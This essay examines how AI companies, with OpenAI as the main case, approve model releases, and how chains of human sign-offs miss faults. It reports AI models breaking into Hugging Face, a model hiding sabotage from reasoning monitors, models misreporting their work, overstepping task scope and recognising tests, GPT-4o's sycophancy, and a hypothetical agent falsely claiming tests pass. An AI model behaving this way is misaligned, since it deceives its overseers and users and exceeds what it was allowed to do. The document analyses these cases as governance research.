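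The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates. That person decides whether to release the model and accepts the residual risk. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the SAG. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it can't block a release by objecting or by prolonging its review.

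The board of directors oversees the CEO. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee can review decisions and demand reports under the framework, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. But the framework doesn't require the CEO to get the board's approval before a release.

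OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked capability and its reasons for a major release, though it may redact them. Internally, it records the decision and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and employees can ask for a summary. OpenAI doesn't specifically list the SAG's recommendation among the things it will publish, so people outside the company may not learn of it if the CEO overrules the group.

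### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's April 2025 framework described the kinds of safeguards and security controls required for High models, but not for Critical ones, the most dangerous level. For Critical models, it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on GreaterWrong, pointed out that the responses to Critical capabilities were still missing. OpenAI had no Critical models at the time. It wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one, but it did not firmly commit to doing so.

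OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reported that the company could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements and extended its monitoring to all agentic uses of the model, including training and testing.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. The pause also followed an incident in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way.

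OpenAI appears to have approved its first Critical model before it rewrote its Preparedness Framework, under a version that didn't say what safeguards such a model needs. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The post linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

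Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. Its August and September posts describe concrete requirements. For example, when a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

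These results are encouraging, but they aren't a standard, which would define in advance which results were too poor for release. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would have stopped Astra's release, or whether the company would have added another monitor and released it anyway.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that covers its legal obligations, says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. If OpenAI had applied that practice strictly to Astra, it would have halted all of the model's development on 7 August until it had specified the safeguards. Instead, it halted some of the development and continued work that met the new security requirements while it developed others.

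OpenAI also accepted a known weakness when it released Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes hide sabotage from the monitors that read its reasoning when testers pushed it to. OpenAI judged this tolerable partly because Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. Under the framework, the CEO or a delegate accepts such risks.

The overview mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation before staff can use a model internally. This check sounds stricter than the SAG's advice, but the overview doesn't specify who, if anyone, can waive it.

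### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Waymo

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a problem with how often its rulebook changes. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in about three months, from version 3.0 on 24 February to version 3.3 on 26 May. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons.

Frequent revision keeps the rules up to date with the models. But readers then learn less from a statement that a model complied with the policy, because the company can change a requirement shortly before a model would fail it. Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes, so readers can check for this.

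From October 2024, version 2 of Anthropic's policy had the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, introduced Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all of the company's deployed models together instead of each release alone. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

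Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of the company's directors. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the choice of reviewers and brief it regularly. These powers don't let the Trust veto a release, but its approval of reviewers is still valuable because a company choosing its own reviewer has an incentive to choose a lenient one.

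The people who approve releases increasingly have to rely on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work. Readers can challenge such a report in detail, which is hard to do with a bare statement that the model is below the threshold.

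On paper, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives committees more authority than OpenAI's SAG has, since the SAG only advises. If a model reaches one of DeepMind's critical capability levels, its developers must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for the proposed use. General release can go ahead only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version lists three councils as examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council. The difference from OpenAI may be smaller in practice, because the framework doesn't explain what happens if senior executives disagree with a council.

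| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or delegate | Board of directors | Test results, reasons for release and, for High models and above, safeguards |
| Anthropic | Internal teams; outside reviewers, whom the Trust can request | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2) | The Trust's new powers include no veto | Risk Reports, safety roadmaps and system cards |
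| Google DeepMind | Teams that write the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not specified | Model cards |

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, makes the same kind of decision each time it updates its driving software, but with risks that are easier to measure. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò et al., 2025) sets out the company's approval guidelines. Reviewers assess a proposed release against a set of criteria and judge whether the residual risk is unreasonable. The guidelines also cover who should be involved in the decision. Favarò and colleagues warn other companies that the criteria won't work without good safety management.

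An AI company could copy Waymo's practice of agreeing on the criteria before it sees the results, but the measurements would be harder to copy. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles, so the company can estimate how often a new version will crash and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. OpenAI has no comparable record of attempts to build biological weapons with its models and can't wait for one to accumulate, so its CEO has to accept a risk that nobody can estimate nearly as well.

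### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference, a natural occasion to promote a new model (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

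*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. In some tests it misreported its actions, and it tended to go beyond its task without checking first. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal didn't name.

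These faults are more serious when they occur together. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test and leaves it to work for three hours. If the agent deletes the test and says so, the programmer can restore it, but if it instead reports that everything now passes, the programmer may release faulty software.

Jain announced the decision, but it is unclear from the news reports who made it. Under the framework, it would have been the CEO or a delegate. But the decision may not have gone through the framework, because deception and overstepping are not among its three tracked capabilities. They could have come up in the Safeguards Report, since OpenAI can't cite obedience to instructions as a reason that a model with dangerous hacking skills is safe if tests show that the model disobeys. OpenAI may also have applied a separate standard for its products. Jain spoke of an "extremely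 high bar" for models that reach users, and the framework contains no such bar for ordinary misbehaviour.

The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do under pressure, because OpenAI gave up fairly little by refusing. GPT-6 Astra was new, and OpenAI had no obvious gap to fill, since it had added two smaller GPT-6 models the week before and said that more were coming. Releasing a model known to be more deceptive would also have been embarrassing, because OpenAI was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in and its CEO, Sam Altman, had just endorsed a call for slower AI development. A refusal would be stronger evidence if a competitor were ahead and OpenAI had nothing else to offer.

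Seven weeks later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's safety tests, includes a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to the card's main findings, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

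The card's main findings don't show that OpenAI fixed everything that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. They compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last one released, and leave out GPT-6.1 Astra. Overstepping may be back to about its earlier level, but honest reporting, or at least one part of it, is still worse than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presumably judged the remaining fault small enough to accept, but it hasn't published the results that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to reach alongside the new model's results on the same tests. A change board that had sent back a proposal would normally ask for that comparison.

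The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore indicate a decline, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in actual use. This is plausible, though the size of the effect is hard to know.

### Advice without a veto

Critics object that these frameworks don't bind the companies that write them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue this about OpenAI's framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They examined what the framework demands, requests, encourages or allows, and compared the risks it covers with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that it requests evaluation of only a small minority of those risks and allows the CEO to release systems with very dangerous capabilities.

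The second finding is more important, and it seems right as a reading of the text. The framework requires adequate safeguards for High and Critical models, but the CEO makes the final decision on whether they are adequate, with or without the SAG's advice. The first finding is less damaging because OpenAI deals with some other risks elsewhere, such as political persuasion, which it moved to its usage rules and misuse investigations. A study of the text also can't show how the company behaves. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though no published rule clearly required it to.

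California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the act and to summarize its approach publicly under the European Union's code of practice. This framework covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and rules out deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels.

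OpenAI still judges what is acceptable. For details of how OpenAI makes release decisions, the document refers readers back to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* that gives the CEO the final say. A regulator could probably show that OpenAI had skipped a promised assessment, but would have much more trouble showing that the CEO had weighed a completed one badly.

There is a respectable case against giving the SAG a veto. One person makes the final decision and answers for it, as on Apollo's change board. A committee that could block releases would blur that responsibility, and a CEO could blame it for whatever it let through. A group that answers only for safety may also give too little weight to the downsides of delay. Delay can itself make things less safe, because a new model sometimes behaves better than the one it replaces, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. In an emergency,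 someone also has to be able to act before a committee finishes its discussion.

This is a good argument for having one person decide, but a weaker one for OpenAI's arrangement, because naming a decision-maker only helps if someone else can hold that person to account. OpenAI's CEO chooses the advisers, can proceed without them and runs a company that earns money from the release. Marta Duarte, the insurer's head of claims, would at least have to deal with the customers who received wrong answers, but most of the people a severe AI accident would harm have no connection with OpenAI.

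The board is supposed to fill that gap and can reverse a decision, but it has to know when to do so. The framework gives the board's committee "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for reports, but doesn't explicitly require the CEO to tell it about every disagreement with the SAG. If the CEO overrules the SAG and releases the model the next day, the committee might not start its review until the model is already in use.

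A veto alone wouldn't solve this either, because the CEO could appoint members who were unlikely to use it, or replace those who did when their one-year terms ended. It would probably help more if the board's committee appointed the SAG and the CEO had to send the committee written reasons before releasing a model against the group's advice. The CEO would still make the decision and be accountable for it. OpenAI could also state in each system card whether the SAG had recommended the release.

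## Why several sign-offs can miss the same fault

A reviewer who can block a release still has to notice that something is wrong. Organisations collect several sign-offs partly so that if the security team misses a fault, the lawyer or the evaluators may catch it. This gives less protection when the reviewers tend to miss the same things.

### The arithmetic of a sign-off chain

Suppose each of k reviewers catches a fault with probability c, independently of the others. Each reviewer misses the fault with probability 1 − c, so the whole chain misses it with probability (1 − c)^k. If c is 0.7, one reviewer misses 30% of faults, two together miss 9% and four together miss 0.8%. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

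Now suppose some faults don't appear in the evidence the reviewers read. The insurer's five reviewers all used a test copy with the old policy wording, so none could have found an error that appears only with the new wording. If a share b of all faults is invisible to every reviewer, the miss rate is b + (1 − b)(1 − c)^k. With b at 0.1, four reviewers miss 10.7% of faults. A fifth reviewer lowers this only to 10.2%, and no number of extra reviewers can bring it below 10%.

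Reviewers may also try less hard because they know others are checking. If c falls to 0.25, four reviewers miss 32% of faults even when every fault is visible, which is slightly worse than one careful reviewer.

| Reviewers | Chance that each catches a visible fault (c) | Share of faults that nobody can see (b) | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 10.7% |
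| 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 32% |

However, a fall in c from 0.7 to 0.25 is very large. If c fell to 0.5, four reviewers would still miss only about 6% of visible faults. Extra reviewers therefore do harm only when each reviewer makes far less effort, but even a modest blind spot removes most of their benefit.

### When more guards make a site less safe

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. The designer Don Norman summarises Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

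One reason is common-mode failure, in which a single event defeats every backup. Norman's example is the DC-10 airliner, whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage. When an accident destroyed that part, the aircraft lost all its hydraulics. Similarly, a fault that no reviewer can see gets past every sign-off. Another reason is shirking, where people check less carefully because others are also checking. The last is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they trust the safeguards. A product manager who knows that five reviewers will read a change request may write it less carefully.

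Norman adds the case of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the reviewers missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, and that fewer would have had a better chance of finding it. That may be so, but a shared blind spot would explain the missed fault equally well. If all the reviewers had compared the spacecraft with the same wrong drawing, they would all have approved it, however diligent they were.

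Sagan illustrated shirking with a model that Bunn (2004) examined in a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In this model, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Under the formula above, two guards together are 84% effective, four are barely better than one, and six are useless because each one's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

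Bunn then assumed that each new guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points. With this change, the group's effectiveness peaks at about 92% and declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, it quickly reaches almost 100% and stays there. No public data showed which curve was right, so the model shows only that shirking could cancel the benefit of extra guards. Bunn also pointed out that people can be braver in a larger group. Guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might have fought if there had been more of them. A reviewer with an awkward doubt may also find it easier to speak up when a colleague shares it.

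Later theoretical work supports parts of Sagan's warning. *Redundancy and Reliability* shows mathematically that free-riding can make a system with more backups less reliable. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Common-mode errors made the system backfire, but overcompensation did not. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode errors worse. A simulation's results depend on how strong its author assumes each mechanism to be, so we need evidence from people doing real checks.

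### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have used double sign-offs for decades. Before a nurse gives a patient certain drugs, a second nurse must check the dose. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) says American hospitals took the idea from engineering in the 1960s without testing whether it reduced errors on a ward.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. For nearly 70% of the doses, the hospital's policy required an independent double-check, in which each nurse carries out every step separately. The nurses did this only 1% of the time. In 93% of checks they shared information, so the second nurse already knew what the first expected to find. The researchers found no link between double-checking and the number or severity of errors.

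We can learn little about independent checks from that result, because there were hardly any to study. But it does show that busy people often don't check independently, even when a rule requires it. A company's lawyer is in the second nurse's position when a change request arrives with a note that the evaluation and security teams are both satisfied. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, also warns that a completed record doesn't show that a check was independent or attentive. The same is true of a signature in a change record.

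Westbrook and colleagues compared single checks with independent double-checks in a randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026). In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, giving some sets of drugs with single checks and others with independent double-checks, in random order. The researchers had planted errors in both. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double-checks caught 77.7%. The formula predicts about 89% for two fully independent nurses, so the second check produced roughly half of the improvement expected in theory.

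The average combines two groups with very different results. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with double-checks, close to the 86% expected if the two checks were independent. Nurses with less than five years' experience got no measurable benefit from the second check. They caught 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double-checks, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also did noticeably better when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair, which suggests that they relied on the colleague who checked after them.

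Reduced effort may not explain the whole shortfall. Some errors are probably hard for any nurse to spot, so two attentive nurses will both miss them. In the formula, these errors belong in b, and telling the nurses to concentrate won't reduce b.

Westbrook argues that hospitals should end compulsory double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites a children's intensive care unit in the US that dropped the requirement for high-risk drugs. Researchers followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. An earlier systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

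PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* draws a different conclusion from the same literature. It defends double-checks for selected drugs, noting that none of seven studies found fewer errors with single checks. This reading seems fair, and Westbrook's own trial supports it for experienced nurses. The case against compulsory double-checks rests mainly on their cost and on how nurses carry them out.

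PSQH also mentions that, in one of those studies, inexperienced nurses sometimes suspected an error but were talked out of acting on it by a more experienced colleague. In such cases the second person makes the outcome worse, because the first had already caught the mistake. The hospital staff interviewed for *Double checking medicines* described deference to authority too, along with reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

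### Relying on the other reviewer

Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less responsible for something because others share the duty. Social loafing is the resulting drop in effort on a shared task. Laboratory experiments can measure this drop more directly than hospital studies because the researchers control what each participant believes about their partner.

In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants checked an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. Some checked alone and others shared the checking with a partner. Partners who expected the researchers to evaluate only the team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, these pairs did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback on their individual performance worked about as hard as people working alone,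 and these pairs did better than one person.

Two later experiments had more encouraging results. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched 320 images for a rare target, a task designed to resemble reading mammograms. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who inspected the images one after the other, without seeing each other's marks, found 71%, slightly more than the formula predicts for two independent inspectors. In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first, but the pairs still found far more targets than individuals.

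Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference, because the 2024 participants had only one task. If so, many sign-off chains are more like the 2018 experiments. The insurer's privacy officer reviews the model swap between other duties, and nobody will ever work out how many faults that officer found or missed.

People can also loaf without realising it. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. About half worked alone, and the rest checked boards that a robot had apparently already inspected. The robot marked every defect correctly until the last part of the experiment, when it missed five. Participants working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects. Those who worked after the robot found 3.3, yet they had moved the viewing window over almost all of each board and reported trying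 hard.

Reviewers of AI releases often start from the results of automated tests. An evaluator who looks at every one of 3,000 conversations that software has marked as correct may still notice less than someone who marks them from scratch.

In these experiments, loafing reduced detection by about a fifth to a quarter. A similar reduction would lower c from 0.7 to a little over 0.5, and four reviewers together would still miss only about 5% of visible faults. Effort might fall further in a longer chain, where each person can rely on more colleagues. On the evidence so far, though, shared blind spots are probably the bigger problem for a chain of four or five sign-offs.

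### How a doubt got lost before the Challenger launch

The formula also assumes that a fault is harmless once anyone has caught it. In practice, the reviewer has to report it and persuade someone who can stop the release. If this works only half the time, a reviewer with a c of 0.7 has an effective c of 0.35, and four such reviewers let through 18% of visible faults instead of 0.8%.

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its seven crew on 28 January 1986 after seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that contractors had certified in writing that their parts were ready, project managers at NASA's centres had reviewed those certificates, and two further levels of management had reviewed the results. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of earlier damage to the seals,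 but the manager of the booster project had waived it for six flights in a row. The readiness paperwork for the flight was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problems, and the top two levels of management didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

The senior managers were therefore reviewing evidence that no longer showed the fault. According to the commission, NASA played down the joint problems in management briefings even as the problems grew in number and severity.

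On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned how cold the next morning would be and raised the alarm. One NASA manager on the first conference call, Judson Lovingood, understood them to be recommending a delay. Another, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions to look into, and decided not to pass the matter to the next level. Thiokol then recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F. Its managers later reversed that position, although its engineers still objected. The officials who approved the launch did not know about the written recommendation or the continuing objections. The commission that investigated the accident thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

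The timing also reversed the burden of proof. In a readiness review, a contractor has to certify that its part is fit to fly, so a lack of data is a reason to wait. By the afternoon of 27 January, the mission's managers had decided to continue the countdown and had asked people to call if problems arose. An engineer with a doubt now had to make a case for stopping. This was especially hard for Thiokol's engineers. They were worried partly because the forecast was far below the temperatures for which they had data, and that lack of data now weakened their case.

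### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI also released an update after experts had expressed a doubt. The update was to GPT-4o, a model that millions of people were using through ChatGPT, and it made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for example for people's mental health, and that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

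The fault came from several changes that OpenAI had combined in one update. In the last part of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the thumbs data probably made the model more sycophantic.

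The update went through four kinds of review before release. The offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and their results generally looked good.

Failing the safety evaluations could block a release, so the update must have passed them. They mostly tested whether malicious users could get the model to cause direct harm, and also covered its answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI was expanding its tests for hallucination and deception, but used those more to track overall progress than to decide on launches.

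In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. It measured thumbs ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. Users seemed to like the new version. Small tests also have statistical limits, but the main problem here was what OpenAI measured.

Finally, experienced staff spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

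OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results because of a few experts' impressions. It launched the update, relying on the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the model's prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The first users to get the update could have had it for around five days.

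If each of the four reviews had independently had a 70% chance of catching the fault, the chance of all four missing it would have been 0.8%. But the offline and safety evaluations had almost no chance of catching it, because they didn't test for sycophancy. The A/B tests may have favored the faulty model, because they used the same thumbs ratings that had helped to cause the problem, and a more flattering model could be expected to score better on them. If only the expert testers had a 70% chance of catching the fault, the chance of missing it would have been 30%.

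The testers did notice something, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The formula describes a chain in which any reviewer can stop a release, but OpenAI in effect held a vote and let the reviews that could not detect the problem override the only people who could. The programmer Simon Willison reached much the same conclusion in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a blog post named after OpenAI's own. He wrote that the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks.

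This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel that something is slightly off about an update that turns out to be fine. If that happens with every other update, withholding each update that feels off would hold back many good ones and seldom prevent harm. Still, OpenAI could have delayed the launch by a few days to ask the testers what bothered them and turn their answers into a test, such as 50 conversations in which a user announces a bad plan.

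OpenAI promised to consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a rough measurement or an expert's impression and the A/B tests look good. It also said that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- check more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec, the document that describes how they should behave
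- let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The commitment to block releases based on impressions is probably the most valuable of these, since a sycophancy test mainly protects against a fault OpenAI already knows about. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of deception and overstepping is at least consistent with that commitment.

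### Getting more from the same number of reviewers

An organisation with money for one more reviewer will often do better to spend it on different evidence. In the example above, a fifth reviewer cuts the miss rate by half a percentage point, while halving the blind spot cuts it by almost five points. At the insurer, claims staff could play upset customers in long conversations with the assistant, and the lawyer could read transcripts of real disputes instead of the evaluators' sample. If several teams use a language model to mark the assistant's answers, each should use a different one, because a model that marks a wrong answer as right will mislead every team that relies on it.

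Different kinds of evidence can all miss the same fault. OpenAI's reviews used prepared questions, adversarial tests and real users, but none of these measured sycophancy. A simple precaution is to list the faults people are worried about and write next to each one which review would detect it. OpenAI's staff had already discussed sycophancy, so they could have listed it and seen that no review covered it. The list can't help with a fault nobody has thought of, so it's also worth keeping some open-ended testing by people who know the system well.

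Reviewers can also write down their findings before they see anyone else's. This prevents the lawyer from reading the file with the evaluators' approval in mind, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Pairs in Cymek's 2024 experiments did about equally well whether or not the second inspector saw the first one's marks. Nurses told Westbrook's team that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. Marta Duarte, the head of claims, also can't work this way, because she has to see the other reports before she signs.

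Individual feedback has better support, at least from the 2018 experiments, but an organisation can give it only if it knows which faults each reviewer should have caught. Airports solve this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners examine. The insurer could occasionally plant a fault in a practice change request, such as an evaluation report for the wrong version of the prompt, and tell each reviewer privately whether they found it. After a few rounds, it would have a rough estimate of its own c. However, planted faults resemble the ones that somebody has already imagined, so a good score is little evidence that reviewers would catch other kinds.

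Written dissent can keep doubts from being softened as they move up the sign-off chain. Reviewers state their reservations in their own words, even those they can't support with numbers, and the final approver reads that text instead of a summary. A tester's note that "it agreed with me when I was obviously wrong" is more useful to an approver than a report that feedback was broadly positive with some comments on tone. However, Thiokol's first recommendation was in writing, and the people who made the final decision never saw it. The statement therefore has to go directly to the final approver, without needing permission from the managers in between. Reviewers must also believe that objecting won't damage their careers, which a form can't guarantee.

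The last remedy is to name one person for each risk who can block the release because of it. This removes the temptation to leave a problem to somebody else, and it stops good results on one subject from outweighing a bad result on another. But it can also delay good changes. If four people can each block any change, and each independently objects to 10% of good changes, they will hold up about 34% of them. Limiting each person's block to their own subject should reduce these false alarms, provided they have relevant evidence and must explain their objections.

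A vague feeling that the model is slightly off doesn't fall under security, privacy or any other heading, so it might have no owner. One person should therefore be responsible for doubts that fit nowhere else, with the authority to hold a release for a few days while someone investigates. At the insurer, the change manager would be a better choice than the product manager, who wants the 30% saving.

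## Approval delay, review load and changes approved in advance

Waiting for approval can harm customers. When the insurer's board delayed the model swap by a week, customers got about 2,100 more wrong answers about cover than the new model would have given them. The board's condition on flood questions will prevent about 200 wrong answers a day compared with the original proposal, so it will make up for the delay in about 11 days. If the swap had waited a week only because the board meets on Thursdays, customers would have got the extra wrong answers without that later benefit.

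### DORA's finding on external approval

Much of the case against change boards rests on DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), which reports a survey of almost 1,000 people, most of them engineers or managers in technology. Respondents said how far they agreed with statements about their work. DORA's *Survey Questions* gives the wording, which includes "Production changes must be approved by an external body" and a similar statement about senior managers. Other statements covered whether people understood the approval process and could get through it in good time.

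DORA then sorted teams into four groups by how often they released software, how long finished code took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from faults, and their change fail rate (the share of releases that cause a fault needing repair or rollback). A typical team in the lowest group released between once a month and twice a year, took at least a week to recover, and had a change fail rate of 46% to 60%. Respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in this group. DORA tested whether formal approval was linked to lower change fail rates and found no evidence that it was.

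The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approval boards than it looks, because DORA measures the time from finished code to release, which includes any wait for a board. A board that met once a fortnight would worsen a team's result on that measure even if it caught every fault.

The finding on change fail rates matters more, since boards exist to reduce faults. But respondents chose from broad bands, the lowest of which was 0% to 15%, so a team whose board cut its change fail rate from 12% to 3% would have ticked the same box before and after.

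The survey also can't show whether the strict boards or the failing releases came first. DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so some teams may have a strict board because their releases were already failing. DORA took account of industry, company size and the respondents' experience, but old and fragile software could still explain both the board and the faults. DORA found its respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth among people familiar with DevOps, a movement that favours frequent, automated releases, so they may be biased against change boards.

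For AI systems, the survey's biggest limitation is what it counts as a failure. It asked about releases that degraded the service and then needed repair, and gave outages as an example. The insurer's new model, if released as proposed, would have given about 275 wrong flood answers a day, but the release would have counted as a success until somebody noticed the errors and fixed them.

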